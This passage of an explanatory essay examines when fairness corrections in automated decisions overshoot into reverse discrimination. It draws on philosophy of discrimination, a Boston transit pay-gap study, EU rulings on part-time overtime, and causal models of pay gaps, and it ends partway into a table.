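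Another argument is that the individual man did not cause the gap, but his innocence supports a complaint only about losing the six points that an unbiased committee would have let him keep. *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity* (Hertweck, Heitz and Loi, 2020) describes the intuition behind this argument, that it is unfair to burden people because of factors they are not responsible for. A man who applies to medicine is not responsible for how many women apply there. He is not responsible for the committee's bias either, but that does not entitle him to keep the five points it gave him, just as someone who unknowingly buys stolen goods may have to return them.

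Another objection is that the corrected decision depends on sex, since it admits a woman who scores 80 to medicine but rejects a man with the same score. Lisa Newton made a general version of this objection in 1973, during the US debate over job preferences for women and minorities. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Affirmative Action* (2001), she argued that such preferences repeated the injustice of earlier discrimination because they too violated "the public equality which defines citizenship".

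If the objection covers every use of sex, it also rules out local massaging, which uses each person's sex but leaves men and women in the same programme with equal chances. The objection is more convincing when it concerns the effect of sex on the result, and then it applies only to global massaging.

The argument that needs the fewest assumptions starts from the purpose of the correction. If the university wants to remove discrimination, it has a reason to lower the man's chance from 25% to 20% but no further, because at 20% no discrimination in admissions remains. A further cut needs another purpose, such as compensation for past wrongs, and a university that overshoots by mistake has not adopted one.

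Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?* (2022) examines when fairness measures keep their moral value as constraints on a program. Equal overall admission rates would be a poor constraint at the university, because men and women apply to different programmes.

The argument from purpose shows that the designers lack the justification they think they have. It shows that they wrong someone only if we also assume that decision-makers should not disadvantage particular people without a good reason. That assumption is modest, although people disagree about which reasons are good enough.

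### Whether a wrong needs intent or disrespect

An employer or university that overshoots by accident does not mean to disadvantage men. Whether the lack of intent matters depends on what makes discrimination wrong. Philosophers have only recently studied this question in depth, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Discrimination* quotes a 2010 remark that few of them had written about discrimination. Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen groups the main answers by whether they appeal to harm, disrespect or unequal social relations.

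If discrimination is wrong because it harms people, it can be wrong without intent. A shop that overcharges a customer by mistake has not insulted anyone, but it still owes a refund. Lippert-Rasmussen's account also considers what people deserve and gives more weight to harms that fall on the worse off. On that view, the overshoot harms men, but how much the harm matters depends partly on how well off they are.

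On Eidelson's account, discrimination is wrong when it fails to respect someone's standing as a person, either by denying that everyone has equal moral worth or by failing to treat the person as an individual. Beigang's example of the second failure is a landlord who infers from an applicant's religion that they will pay rent late, despite evidence of a secure job and good references. The landlord gives too much weight to group membership and too little to how the applicant has chosen to live.

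The pay example fits this fairly well, because how long people work is partly their own choice, and the corrected pay scale gives that choice less weight for men than for women. The admissions example fits less well, because the university lowers a man's chances in order to balance a total and draws no conclusion about him from his sex.

Beigang set aside the equal-worth condition for automated systems, because it is unclear what it would mean for a program to fail to recognise a person's worth. Beigang turned the other condition into a formal test: a protected attribute, such as sex or disability, must not influence a prediction more than it affects the thing predicted. A severe visual impairment may therefore count against an applicant for a driving licence, but only as much as it affects the risk of accidents. The test concerns predictions, but it extends naturally to admissions. If men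 and women are equally capable, sex should make no difference within a programme. After the correction it makes a difference of 12 points, so the university fails the test whatever it intended.

Deborah Hellman argued in *When Is Discrimination Wrong?* (2008) that discrimination is wrong when it demeans people, and that whether it demeans them depends on its social meaning, not on anyone's motives. A formula that underpays men by accident probably does not demean them in a society with no history of treating men as inferior. On this account, the overshoot could be unfair without being wrongful discrimination. Accounts based on social relations may lead to a similar conclusion, because one mistaken pay formula does not give men a lower rank in society.

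The men may therefore have a complaint even if nobody meant to disadvantage them, but the lack of intent does affect how much blame the designers deserve. Designers who could not have foreseen the overshoot deserve little. That excuse has become weaker since Žliobaitė and colleagues described the problem in 2011, and a university can check for an overshoot by comparing men and women within each programme. If it finds one and keeps the formula, it is disadvantaging the men deliberately.

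### Compensation and its critics

The strongest defences of treating a favoured group worse come from the debate about deliberate preference. Philosophers began to discuss it seriously in 1973, soon after US rules began to require federal contractors, including universities, to set goals for employing women as well as minorities.

In *Preferential Hiring* (1973), Judith Jarvis Thomson defended job preferences for women and minorities as a way to make amends for their past exclusion. She limited the argument to equally qualified candidates but suggested that it might extend further. Robert Simon, George Sher and Alan Goldman replied that preferences help and burden the wrong people, because well-qualified women and minority candidates were the least likely to have suffered from past wrongs and young white men were the least likely to be responsible for them. Bernard Boxill answered that people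 who have suffered less than others may still have a claim to compensation.

The critics' point is stronger against the overshoot than against the policies they had in mind. Thomson's main case was a choice between equals, but requiring equal totals would mean admitting a woman to medicine with a score of 75 and rejecting a man with 86. The 60 women who gain from the extra step also lost nothing through this university's bias. They may have suffered discrimination elsewhere, such as at school, but we can't tell from admissions records alone whether they did or how much it harmed them.

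Mary Anne Warren argued in 1977 that men who lose out because of preferences have probably benefited from discrimination against women at some other time, or will in the future. If so, a preference could make selection fairer overall. This might apply to some of the men who scored 81 to 86, even though the committee's bias did not help them. But Warren's argument rests on probabilities, and it supports a preference only as large as the advantages it offsets. Sher had already objected that a uniform preference is too crude for this purpose, because candidates' backgrounds vary so much.

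Thomas Nagel defended preferential policies on different grounds in *Equal Treatment and Compensatory Discrimination* (1973). He argued that justice does not require them, but that they are not seriously unjust either, because they depart from a system that is already unjust. That system ties economic rewards to credentials, which he considered indefensible. In a later essay, *The Policy of Preference*, he asked whether a better-qualified white man who loses a place to a black person or a woman can complain of injustice.

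If Nagel is right about the system, the man who scored 86 has a weaker claim to his place, but so does the woman who scored 81 and lost her place to the original bias. A defender of preference who thinks her complaint is strong and his is weak must point to something other than the lost place, such as the long exclusion of women or the insult in the bias. These differences make the overshoot a smaller wrong than the original discrimination, but they don't give the university a reason to overshoot.

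### Preferences that aim at more equal opportunity

Goldman criticised preferences as compensation but accepted some as temporary exceptions to hiring by competence. Goldman argued that rational people agreeing on the principles of their society would choose to fill jobs by competence, because this rule gives everyone a chance to succeed through productive work and makes society as a whole better off. But when opportunities are unequal elsewhere, the rule can make existing injustices worse. An employer may then depart from it for a time, if doing so will lead to a fairer distribution when the rule applies again.

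A preference has to actually improve opportunities, and it should end once it has. Designers who overshoot without noticing have no evidence that their correction improves opportunities and no reason to end it, because they believe they are already treating people equally.

*Substantive equality of opportunity* is a broader version of the same concern. Richard Arneson contrasts it with formal equality of opportunity, in which positions are open to everyone and the best-qualified applicants get them. The philosopher Bernard Williams gives an example of why the formal version may not be enough. A society picks its warriors by an open test of strength, but the poor have almost no chance of passing because only the children of the rich eat well enough.

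The example supports addressing the unequal start. Feeding the poor children is an obvious way to do that, and a lower pass mark for them might be another, at least until they are better fed. A university could likewise improve teaching in schools, open more places in medicine or give some applicants a preference. The ideal does not require it to equalise totals for men and women, and a preference by sex would be a poor remedy if the disadvantage came mainly from poverty.

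### Moral defences of statistical parity

In *Group Fairness*, Räz (2021) defends statistical parity. Räz re-examined two influential sets of arguments against it, including those in *Fairness Through Awareness*, and found the case "rather weak". Räz also held that parity has a distinctive role that decision-makers should balance against other kinds of fairness. That is a reason to care about a gap in totals, but it does not by itself require closing the whole gap regardless of the harm to comparable people.

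Hertweck and colleagues tried to say when parity is morally required. They distinguished people's potential at birth, the abilities they later develop, and the measurements a decision-maker sees, such as a CV. Group differences can arise through what they call *life's bias*, when unequal circumstances affect how people develop their potential, or *measurement bias*, when a test misjudges the resulting abilities. As an example of life's bias, members of a group with less money may have to take odd jobs instead of unpaid internships, and so become less qualified.

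One plausible rule would have a decision-maker enforce parity if, and only if, the groups have the same potential at birth and the later difference between them comes from either measurement bias or an *unjust* life's bias. The word "unjust" matters because theories of justice disagree about which influences are acceptable. Luck egalitarians object to inequalities for which people are not responsible. Others would accept the effects of parents reading bedtime stories to their children, even if the habit is more common in some cultures.

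Hertweck and colleagues rejected the rule because of two counterexamples. In the first, discrimination has forced many members of one group to live near polluting factories, so more of their babies develop a severe disorder. A treatment before birth prevents it but causes recurrent migraines, and a perfectly accurate test identifies which babies need the treatment. The rule calls for equal treatment rates because injustice caused the difference between the groups. But equalizing the rates would mean withholding the treatment from a baby who needs it or giving migraines to one who doesn't, which would harm someone and benefit nobody.

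This is strong evidence that an unjust cause does not always justify parity. But it is harder to apply to jobs or university places, which almost every applicant wants. At the university, equal totals would harm 60 men but give 60 women places they would otherwise not have. The men's complaint therefore has to be weighed against the women's interests, whereas no one has an interest that conflicts with the baby's complaint.

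In the second counterexample, rescue drones search for people after a flood. One group lives mostly in a crowded city and the other mostly in thinly populated suburbs, and no injustice led them there. If the drones go wherever they can save the most people, people in the city group might be ten times as likely to survive as those in the suburban group. Hertweck and colleagues argued that fairness calls for more equal chances because everyone needs rescue equally, though a good policy would balance this against the number of lives saved.

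The flood example shows that a factor can explain a gap without justifying it. The rescuers could correct the gap without reverse discrimination by sending more drones to the suburbs, because two neighbours from different groups would still have the same chance. They would overshoot only if they equalised the totals by favouring one group over the other on the same street. The example therefore supports reducing the influence of location, much as the university could make its two programmes equally selective.

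The rule's premise that injustice shaped men's and women's choices of programme comes closest to justifying equal totals with different treatment. If injustice produced the whole difference in those choices, a 12-point preference might offset it. But a university that accepts this no longer regards choice of programme as a legitimate explanation, so by its own standards it is not overshooting.

### Why these defences do not fit an unnoticed overshoot

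Each argument for deliberate preference implies something about how large the preference should be:

| Purpose of the preference | What should determine its size |
|---|---|
| Compensation for past wrongs | How much the recipients lost |
| Offsetting unfair advantages | How much those advantages helped other candidates |
| More equal opportunity in future | What improves later opportunities |
| Undoing the unjust causes of a gap | How much of the gap those causes produced |

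The size of the overshoot depends on where men and women apply and how much admission rates differ between programmes. A change in either could shrink the overshoot without reducing what women had lost through past discrimination, so an unnoticed overshoot could match the right amount of compensation only by coincidence.

An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Affirmative Action* describes the goals that US employers set under affirmative action as forecasts. An institution estimated how many women and minorities it would select if it did not discriminate, and treated a shortfall as a signal to re-examine its practices. By that method, the university's goals would be to admit 24% of women and 36% of men, the same rates that result from correcting only the unexplained part. Courts sometimes ordered stronger measures, including temporary quotas, but the purpose of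 these measures was to make institutions stop discriminating.

A deliberate preference can also be examined. An employer can state its reasons, set a limit and answer objections from the people it disadvantages. It can do none of this for a preference it does not know about. The result might still be defensible if the women who gained had suffered equivalent wrongs elsewhere. But the employer would then have done the right thing by luck, and it would need to find evidence of those wrongs before it could justify continuing.

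### The claim of equal harm

In their 2019 survey, Mehrabi and colleagues described reverse discrimination as "equally harmful and undesirable", attributing the point to earlier research on explainable discrimination. Žliobaitė and colleagues had called it "undesirable as well" in their 2011 paper, a phrase that doesn't imply the harms are equal. The claim that they are equal needs evidence about how much each kind of discrimination harms people.

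The claim is plausible for one applicant in one decision. The man who scored 86 and the woman who scored 81 each lose a place in medicine that an unbiased committee would have given them. His sex doesn't make the place worth less to him, and neither did anything to deserve losing it.

The overshoot and the original discrimination need not have equal total effects, because the size of the overshoot depends on the explained part of the gap and the size of the original discrimination depends on the unexplained part. In the university example, the original bias denied 50 women a place, and the correction denies 60 men a place that they would have had under equal treatment.

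Losses of the same size can matter differently depending on a person's history. A woman the committee rejects may have been treated similarly at school and may be again at work, with each loss making the next more likely. Warren assumed that men who lose through a preference will usually benefit from bias in other decisions. That assumption concerned a society with widespread discrimination against women, and it may not hold for every man or in every field. A man who is poor or belongs to an ethnic minority may already have faced disadvantages, and a correction based only on sex would add to them.

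How much the harm accumulates also depends on how widely people use the system. Žliobaitė and colleagues warned that a badly trained model can discriminate systematically, which they considered far more harmful than single cases. The same applies to a badly corrected model. If one university overshoots, a rejected man can apply to another, but if every university uses the same correction, he may face the same disadvantage each time.

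Stigma is the clearest difference. Discrimination against women has often expressed the belief that they are less capable, and on Hellman's account that message is what makes it wrong. A man who loses a place because of a miscalculated total may resent the decision, but it does not suggest that men are bad at medicine.

The comparison supports a narrower claim than the survey's. An individual can lose as much from reverse discrimination as from the original discrimination, but the wider harm is likely to be smaller where the original discrimination was part of a long and widespread pattern. That does not excuse the overshoot, since a correction worth making can still harm some people unnecessarily.

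### Effects on the group that the correction favours

Critics often argue that preferential treatment hurts the people it is meant to help, for example by making others doubt that a successful woman earned her place. An essay in The New York Review of Books discussed the related claim that any racial distinction, even one intended to benefit minorities, encourages prejudice against them. The essay described such claims as complex and controversial judgements about facts, and argued that it was far too early to decide whether preferential treatment did more harm than good. Preferences also can't raise doubts about whether someone earned their place unless people know or suspect that the preferences exist. This makes such doubts a less obvious risk when an overshoot goes unnoticed, although they could appear once someone discovers it.

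Better evidence exists for a more direct harm, which arises when a "favourable" decision is bad for the person who receives it. In McConvey and colleagues' study of a Canadian college, one correction would have led advisors to miss more of the international students who needed help. Mehrabi and colleagues describe research showing that some common definitions of fairness can fail to help disadvantaged groups over time and can sometimes harm them. A loan, for example, may hurt a borrower who cannot repay it.

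Hertweck and colleagues make a similar point about university places, which may harm students who are not ready for the course. Whether this applies to the women who scored 75 to 80 depends on what the test measures. If students with those scores usually complete the medical course, the extra places benefit the women, and only the rejected men are harmed. If many of them fail, the correction harms some women as well.

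## Whether working hours are a legitimate explanation

A correction overshoots only if the factor it leaves out is a fair reason for different outcomes. Žliobaitė and colleagues wrote that different working hours "may be an appropriate reason" for different salaries. The women in the Adult data worked six hours a week less than the men on average, but the records do not show why. Some may have wanted shorter hours. Others may have had to leave early to look after children, or had managers who gave the extra shifts to men. If unfair treatment caused part of the difference in hours, comparing men and women who work the same hours misses its effect on pay. Raising women's hourly pay above men's might then be a remedy instead of an overshoot.

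### Tainted variables

A *tainted variable* is a factor that is offered as an explanation but is itself partly a product of discrimination. Controlling for such a factor means comparing only people with the same value of it. This understates discrimination because it treats the results of earlier unfairness as a neutral starting point.

Suppose a company pays everyone $500 a year for each hour worked per week. Its men average 42 hours a week and $21,000 a year, while its women average 36 hours and $18,000. The difference in hours explains the whole $3,000 gap. But suppose managers routinely refused women's requests for extra shifts, and women would otherwise have averaged 40 hours. Discrimination then accounts for $2,000 of the gap, which would not show up in a comparison of men and women who work the same hours.

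Discrimination can also affect how a factor is rewarded. A company might set a low hourly rate for part-time work because mostly women do it, much as an admissions committee might make medicine harder to enter because women prefer it. Men and women who work part time would receive the same low rate, so comparing their pay would not reveal the discrimination.

The problem also arises in health care. *Machine learning fairness notions* describes a program that used patients' past health spending to predict their future spending. The program was biased against Black Americans because they had spent less than white Americans. If poor access to care kept their spending down, their low spending partly reflected that disadvantage.

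Even so, discrimination that affects working hours does not justify equalizing average pay. In the company example, raising women's average pay by $3,000 would exceed the effect of the refusals by $1,000. A $2,000 raise for every woman would match the average loss but distribute the money wrongly. If only half of the women had asked for extra shifts, the refusals would have cost them an average of $4,000 each, and the raise would make up only half of that. The other women, who lost nothing from the refusals, would earn $2,000 more than men with the same hours.

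### Bus and train operators in Boston

*Why Do Women Earn Less Than Men?* (Bolotnyy and Emanuel, 2021) studies a workplace where men and women had the same pay scale and the same formal choices. It uses time-card records from 2011 to 2017 for 3,011 full-time bus and train operators at the Massachusetts Bay Transportation Authority (MBTA), about 30% of them women. A union agreement set hourly wages by length of service. Seniority also decided who chose schedules first and who was offered overtime first, which left managers little room for favouritism.

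Women still earned 11% less than men, about $1,287 a week against $1,447. Men worked 1.5 more hours of overtime a week and took 1.3 fewer hours of unpaid leave. At the average hourly wage of $32.68, with overtime paid at one and a half times that rate, these differences are worth about $116 a week, most of the $160 gap.

To equalize average weekly pay by raising women's wages, the MBTA would have had to raise them by about 12%. A woman would then have earned more than a man with the same seniority who drove the same route for the same hours. A correction that compared people with the same hours would have changed very little.

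The records also show that the difference in overtime hours depended on how far ahead the MBTA offered the work. When operators could sign up three months ahead, men worked only 7% more overtime than women. When the offer came on the day of the shift or the day before, men worked almost twice as much overtime as women. Unmarried women with dependents worked 6% less planned overtime than men, but about 60% less at short notice.

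This contrast fits with women having more duties at home that they cannot rearrange quickly, which is how Bolotnyy and Emanuel interpreted it. A simple preference for shorter hours would not produce it. They had no direct record of who did the childcare, and inferred from tax forms whether operators had dependents. The gap was also 10% among operators without recorded dependents, although some of them may have cared for parents or grandchildren. Because the job required applicants to be available at any hour, the researchers thought the differences could be larger in the general population.

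### Long hours, children and official pay gaps

Overtime premiums make pay rise faster than hours. At $32 an hour, with time and a half after 40 hours, a 40-hour week pays $1,280 and a 50-hour week pays $1,760. The second week is 25% longer but pays 37.5% more. Bolotnyy and Emanuel cite a 2014 paper by the economist Claudia Goldin, who noted that earnings differences are larger in jobs where employers value long, uninterrupted hours or being on call. Dividing pay by hours does not remove the effect of hours in such jobs. In the overtime example, the person who works 50 hours averages $35.20 an hour, while the person who works 40 earns $32.

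Research on parenthood gives another reason to be cautious about controlling for hours. A 2018 study by Henrik Kleven and colleagues found that the birth of a child creates a gap of about 20% between men's and women's earnings. Differences in employment, hours worked and wage rates all contributed. Controlling for hours therefore leaves out one of the ways parenthood lowers women's pay relative to men's.

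Figures from the Central Statistical Bureau of Latvia for 2025 show a similar pattern by age. Women under 25 earned 9.3% less per hour than men, while the gap was 18.0% at ages 35 to 44 and 18.5% at ages 45 to 54. This pattern is consistent with parenthood lowering women's pay but does not establish it, because the older groups also began their careers in a different labour market.

The European Union's main official measure, the *unadjusted gender pay gap*, already compares hourly pay. Eurostat (2026) defines it as the difference between men's and women's average gross hourly earnings, as a percentage of men's. The latest EU figure is 11.1%, which Yanatma (2026), writing for Euronews, equated to almost €3,900 a year for the average woman. Germany's gap was 16% in 2024, according to Destatis' *Europe Gender Pay Gap*. Eurostat's *Gender statistics* reports that national gaps in 2022 ranged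 from −0.7% in Luxembourg, where women earned slightly more, to 21.1% in Estonia.

An *adjusted* gap also allows for differences between men's and women's jobs and backgrounds. Statistics Austria (2026) analyses its gap using factors such as occupation, education, length of service and part-time employment. Several of these may be tainted, so an adjusted gap can understate discrimination. Suppose employers pay full-time staff €25 an hour and part-time staff €20 for the same work, and most part-time staff are women. Controlling for part-time employment removes this €5 difference from the adjusted gap, whether or not the employers have a good reason for it.

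### Output, choice and responsibility

Disputes about working hours often mix three separate questions: whether longer hours produce more, whether people chose their hours freely, and whether this employer or someone else is responsible for the difference.

A bus operator who works an extra hour usually drives for that hour, so longer hours are a good reason for more pay. The link between hours and output can be weaker in salaried office work. If one employee needs 42 hours to finish what another finishes in 36, paying the slower one more rewards time at a desk. Hours would then be a poor explanation for a pay gap, even if both employees chose them freely. If men and women in such a job produced the same amount on average, equal average pay could be fair even if their hours differed.

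Even in Boston, higher pay did not always reflect more work. Until July 2017, any time beyond eight hours in a day counted as overtime. Some operators took unpaid medical leave to avoid an undesirable shift, then worked overtime on another day of the same week. An operator who replaced eight regular hours this way worked the same total hours but earned 50% more for those eight. Both men and women took more leave when they had undesirable shifts, but only men worked enough overtime, on average, to replace the lost pay.

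If people choose their hours freely, that supports using hours as an explanation, because a person who prefers more free time to more money has no obvious complaint about earning less. But people's choices also depend on the options they have. In an experiment by Alexandre Mas and Amanda Pallais, which Bolotnyy and Emanuel cite, women were willing to give up almost 40% of their wages to avoid irregular schedules. Some may have disliked such schedules, while others may have had children whom nobody else could pick up from school.

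Even if women do not freely choose to work fewer hours, their employer is not necessarily responsible for the resulting pay gap. If a company refused women shifts because of their sex, it caused the difference in hours and cannot use it to defend the gap. If the difference arises because fathers do less childcare or nurseries close early, a company that pays everyone the same hourly rate has not itself treated women unfairly, and the remedy is mainly up to families and governments. The company may still share some responsibility if it could easily schedule work at times that parents can manage. The MBTA needed short-notice shifts to cover absences and breakdowns, but a manager who calls late meetings out of habit has no such need.

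Whether working hours are a legitimate explanation depends on the purpose of the comparison. If an employer is accused of underpaying women for their work, a difference in hours may explain the pay gap. But if a government wants to know why women have lower incomes or pensions, the difference in hours is part of the problem. Giving women a pay rise because of their sex would also be a crude remedy for unequal care duties, because a single father who works 36 hours a week would earn less than a childless woman who works the same hours in the same job.

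### Proportionate pay for part-time work

Where hours are a fair reason for different pay, they justify only a proportionate difference. Working half as many hours can justify half the pay, but a lower hourly rate needs a separate reason. EU law applies this idea to part-time workers through the principle of *pro rata temporis* ("in proportion to time").

The case summary mind's *EU* describes a simple violation in which a German teacher on a part-time contract worked enough extra hours to match a full-time colleague's total but earned less, because the extra hours paid less than regular ones. The court held that the right test was whether part-time and full-time staff received the same pay for the same number of hours.

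Overtime thresholds are harder to judge. In *MK v Lufthansa CityLine GmbH* (2023), a case before the Court of Justice of the European Union, a pilot worked 90% of full-time hours for 90% of basic pay. On short-haul flights, all pilots earned a higher rate from the 106th flying hour in a month. A threshold proportional to the pilot's contract would have been about 95 hours. The airline argued that the higher rate compensated for an unusually heavy workload, which depended on the hours flown and not on the contract.

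The Court ruled against the identical thresholds. It reasoned that they placed a greater burden on part-time pilots, relative to their working time, and ignored the reasons people work part time, such as duties outside work. The airline and the German government had also confirmed that the thresholds were not based on scientific evidence about workload. The Court added that a wish to save money could not justify discrimination.

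In *KfH Kuratorium für Dialyse und Nierentransplantation* (2024), the Court of Justice of the European Union extended this reasoning to sex discrimination. Two care workers had contracts for 40% and 80% of a 38.5-hour week. Their employer paid a 30% overtime supplement only for hours beyond the full-time total. The Court held that this treated part-time workers less favourably, and that it was also indirect sex discrimination if it disadvantaged a significantly higher proportion of women than of men. According to SHRM, the German court then awarded one of the workers the time credit she had claimed and €250 in compensation.

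Both rulings raise the question of which hours make two workers comparable. Suppose the basic rate is €20 an hour, and a woman contracted for 30.8 hours a week, 80% of full time, works 38.5 hours one week. If the supplement starts when she passes her contracted hours, she earns €816.20. A full-time colleague who works the same 38.5 hours earns €770, or 6% less. The ruling favours part-time workers if total hours are the explanatory attribute, but the two receive equal treatment if the supplement pays for the burden of working beyond the agreed hours, because each earns it from the first extra hour.

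Salazar Larsen, in *Overtime pay for part-time workers in the EU and EEA*, describes these as formal and substantive approaches to equality and supports the later rulings. She argues that people who cannot work full time should not have to meet thresholds designed for those who can. Norway's association of local authorities has objected that the change could raise costs and make full-time jobs less attractive. The objection has some force where the supplement compensates for long hours, because exhaustion depends on total hours worked, but less where it compensates for the disruption of unplanned work.

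The principle of proportion can also disadvantage people who reduce their hours to care for children. In *Alcampo and Others* (2025), a case before the Court of Justice of the European Union, a Spanish cashier had halved her hours for childcare before an accident at work. Spain based her disability pension on her actual pay of €8,341.44 a year, while she argued that it should be based on the full-time figure of €16,236. About 90% of the people who had reduced their hours for childcare between 2020 and 2022 were women.

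The Court allowed the rule. It found that the 90% figure was for the wrong group, because the rule disadvantaged only people who had accidents while working reduced hours, whatever their reason for reducing them. It also noted that EU law does not require governments to give social security advantages to people who have raised children. The pension, unlike the overtime supplements, was at least proportionate to the worker's pay. The Court therefore did not have to decide whether the unequal division of childcare was fair.

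### Other possible explanations

The same questions help with other factors that people offer as explanations:

| Factor | Does it affect the work or decision? | Did the person choose it? | Who may be answerable for group differences? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marital status, "husband" or "wife" | Rarely | Usually, but not as a choice about work | Employers, if they treat married men and women differently |
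| Education | Often | Partly, within limits set by money and schooling | Families, schools and governments |
| Academic rank | Usually, through different duties | No, the university awards it | The university |
| Choice of department | Yes, if admission standards differ | Partly, but upbringing may influence it | Schools, and the university if it sets unfair standards |

The values "husband" and "wife" in the Adult data are the weakest explanation, because they are almost equivalent to sex. Marital status avoids this problem, but an employer can learn little from it about how well someone works. It can also be associated with different behaviour in men and women. Laws often restrict its use. An EU directive on social security forbids indirect sex discrimination by reference to marital or family status, and the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act bars lenders from discriminating on the basis of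 marital status.

Education is a stronger explanation when the job requires it. An employer who needs a qualified engineer can reasonably reject an applicant without the training, even if poor schools are to blame. An employer has a weaker case for demanding a degree when people without one do the work equally well, because the requirement would then turn unequal schooling into unequal pay without a good reason.

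Academic rank needs particular care because the employer that awards it may also cite it in its defence. Suppose a university has 100 male and 100 female academics who are equally good, and it has promoted 60 of the men and 30 of the women to full professor. Full professors earn $120,000 and everyone else earns $90,000, so men average $108,000 and women $99,000. Rank explains the whole $9,000 gap, although biased promotions caused it. If the men had performed better, fair promotions could have produced the same figures, which is why courts have had to consider disputes over professors' performance.

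Whether choice of department is a legitimate explanation depends more on who is making the decision. An admissions committee can fairly say that it did not choose its applicants. The university as a whole has a weaker defence if it discouraged women from applying to some departments or gave too few places to the departments that women preferred.

### Who chooses the explanation

Žliobaitė and colleagues left the choice of explanatory attribute to the law or outside experts, but the law often gives only a general test. *Fair Enough?* (Regoli, Castelnovo and colleagues, 2023) notes that the test in US employment law is whether a practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Neither that test nor the EU's test of a legitimate aim and proportionate means gives a program's designer a list of acceptable attributes.

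Improving predictions is not enough to make an attribute a legitimate explanation. If it were, almost nothing would count as indirect discrimination. Family relationship, for example, helps to predict income in the Adult data, so it would be an acceptable reason to pay women less. Designers may still be tempted to accept any attribute that improves predictions. Regoli and colleagues cite surveys of 2,157 online workers, who tended to consider an attribute fair to use if it was relevant, and often took "relevant" to mean that it made predictions more accurate.

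Using even accurate workforce statistics as a standard of fairness requires a separate argument. *Who Should Be Generated?* notes that women hold 33% of chief executive positions in the United States. That figure may be accurate, but discrimination and barriers to promotion may have helped produce it.

A decision-maker who chooses which factors to allow for can use that choice to hide discrimination. An employer could calculate its unexplained pay gap several times, allowing for hours, then rank, then part-time status, and publish only the smallest result. Each calculation might be correct. Regoli and colleagues describe this kind of selective use of simple tests to make a system look ethical as *fairwashing*.

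An organisation can also choose a criterion because it excludes certain people. Regoli and colleagues describe a report that Amazon's same-day delivery in Boston left out Roxbury, a central neighbourhood where 59% of residents were black, while serving all the areas around it. Amazon said that demographics played no role, and it later extended the service to the whole city. A map of deliveries would not be enough to establish why Amazon had left Roxbury out.

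Critics can manipulate the analysis too. By calling every explanatory attribute tainted without evidence, they can present the whole gap as discrimination and demand an excessive correction. Both sides should therefore have to justify their choices. One safeguard is to require an employer to name its explanatory attributes and give its reasons before it calculates the results. The Lufthansa case shows why timing matters. According to the German court that referred the case, the collective agreements did not mention any objective reason for the identical thresholds, so the argument about workload had little support in the original documents.

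### What to do about a disputed explanation

One response is to correct the cause of the difference in hours and leave the hourly rate alone. A company that refused women extra shifts can start offering them to women and men on equal terms and compensate the women it turned down. Women's average pay will then rise without any man earning less than a woman who does the same work. The compensation will also go to those who lost money, if the company kept records of who asked for shifts.

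The Boston study shows that it matters how an earnings gap is narrowed. In March 2016, the MBTA made it harder to take unpaid medical leave. In July 2017, it began to pay overtime only after 40 hours in a week, which made it harder to replace regular hours with overtime. The earnings gap fell from 12% to 9% after the first change and to 6% after the second. But people who had relied on medical leave began to take more unexcused leave, which could lead to suspension or dismissal. Bolotnyy and Emanuel concluded that the changes, especially the restriction on leave, hurt women more than men, even though they narrowed the gap.

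A better remedy would make extra work easier to plan. The MBTA already scheduled some operators to stand by during fixed eight-hour periods. It could have scheduled more of them and relied less on last-minute offers. This would have cost money on days when nobody was absent, so its value would have depended on how often the MBTA needed cover.

Some decision-makers cannot correct the cause of a disparity. A bank that lends on the basis of income, for example, does not set its customers' wages. If past discrimination has lowered women's incomes, the bank could favour women over men with the same income, but Regoli and colleagues say they do not know whether this would help to end gender bias in the long run. Income also affects whether a borrower can repay, even when discrimination has lowered it, so ignoring income could harm some women by giving them loans they cannot repay.

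Another response is to report the gap both with and without the disputed attribute. For the company that pays everyone $500 for each weekly hour, the results depend on how much of the six-hour difference counts as legitimate:

| Treatment of the difference in hours | Explained part | Unexplained part |
|---|---|---|
| All six hours legitimate | $3,000 | $0 |
| Two hours legitimate, four due to refused shifts | $1,000 | $2,000 |
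| No hours legitimate | $0 | $3,000 |

The first and last rows show how much the result depends on whether working hours are a legitimate explanation, but they do not justify taking the midpoint. Using the middle row requires evidence of what caused the difference in hours, such as records of shift requests. Causal models offer a formal way to divide an attribute's influence into legitimate and illegitimate parts. Without evidence of the cause, an employer that equalises average pay cannot know whether it is correcting past discrimination or correcting too much.

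## Causal models that allow part of an attribute's influence

Records of sex, hours and pay look the same whether women asked for shorter weeks or managers gave the overtime to men. An employer who wants to remove only the unfair part of a pay gap must therefore know or assume what caused the difference in hours. Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017) proved more generally in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* that two processes can produce identical data even though only one of them discriminates, so no test that uses the data alone can always tell them apart.

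Correlations can also suggest the opposite of the true effect. *Fair Inference on Outcomes* (Nabi and Shpitser, 2017) describes a hypothetical employer who hires 5.95% of applicants with a criminal conviction and 5.15% of those without one, so a conviction seems to help slightly. But the employer hires 6% of men with a conviction and 20% of men without one. For women, the figures are 1% and 5%. The overall rates are misleading because almost all the applicants with convictions are men, whom the employer prefers.

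In that example, the analyst should compare people of the same sex, because sex affects both convictions and hiring. Comparing people who work the same hours, by contrast, removes part of the effect of sex on pay, because sex affects pay partly through hours. The arithmetic is the same in both cases, so the analyst needs to know what causes what to choose the comparison that answers the question.

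### Reading a causal diagram

In a *causal diagram*, each factor is a point, and an arrow runs from each cause to its effects. In a simple diagram of pay, one arrow runs from sex to hours worked and another from hours worked to pay. A third runs directly from sex to pay if the company pays men and women differently for the same hours. The influence along this third arrow is the *direct effect* of sex, and the influence that passes through hours worked is an *indirect effect*.

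A *spurious effect* arises when something else influences both the sensitive attribute and the outcome. *Fairness in Decision-Making* (Zhang and Bareinboim, 2018) describes a hypothetical company that hires only people with a higher education, in a society where education makes people less religious. The company hires fewer believers, but changing an applicant's religion would not change the decision. Nabi and Shpitser saw no such problem for sex, because it is determined randomly at conception.

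If pay depends linearly on each factor, the direct, indirect and spurious effects add up to the total gap. If hours are also the only indirect link between sex and pay, and nothing hidden affects both hours and pay, the direct effect equals the unexplained part of the earlier decomposition. The causal model adds the conditions under which the unexplained part measures an effect of sex.

### Three corrections for one pay gap

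Consider an invented company that pays $500 a year for each weekly hour, plus $2,000 for men. Men average 42 hours and women 36. Two of the six extra hours exist because managers offer overtime to men first, and the other four come from choices that everyone involved accepts as fair. Men therefore average $23,000 and women $18,000, a gap of $5,000. Suppose the company closes some or all of this gap by raising women's pay:

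| Correction | Amount removed | Women's average pay afterwards | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
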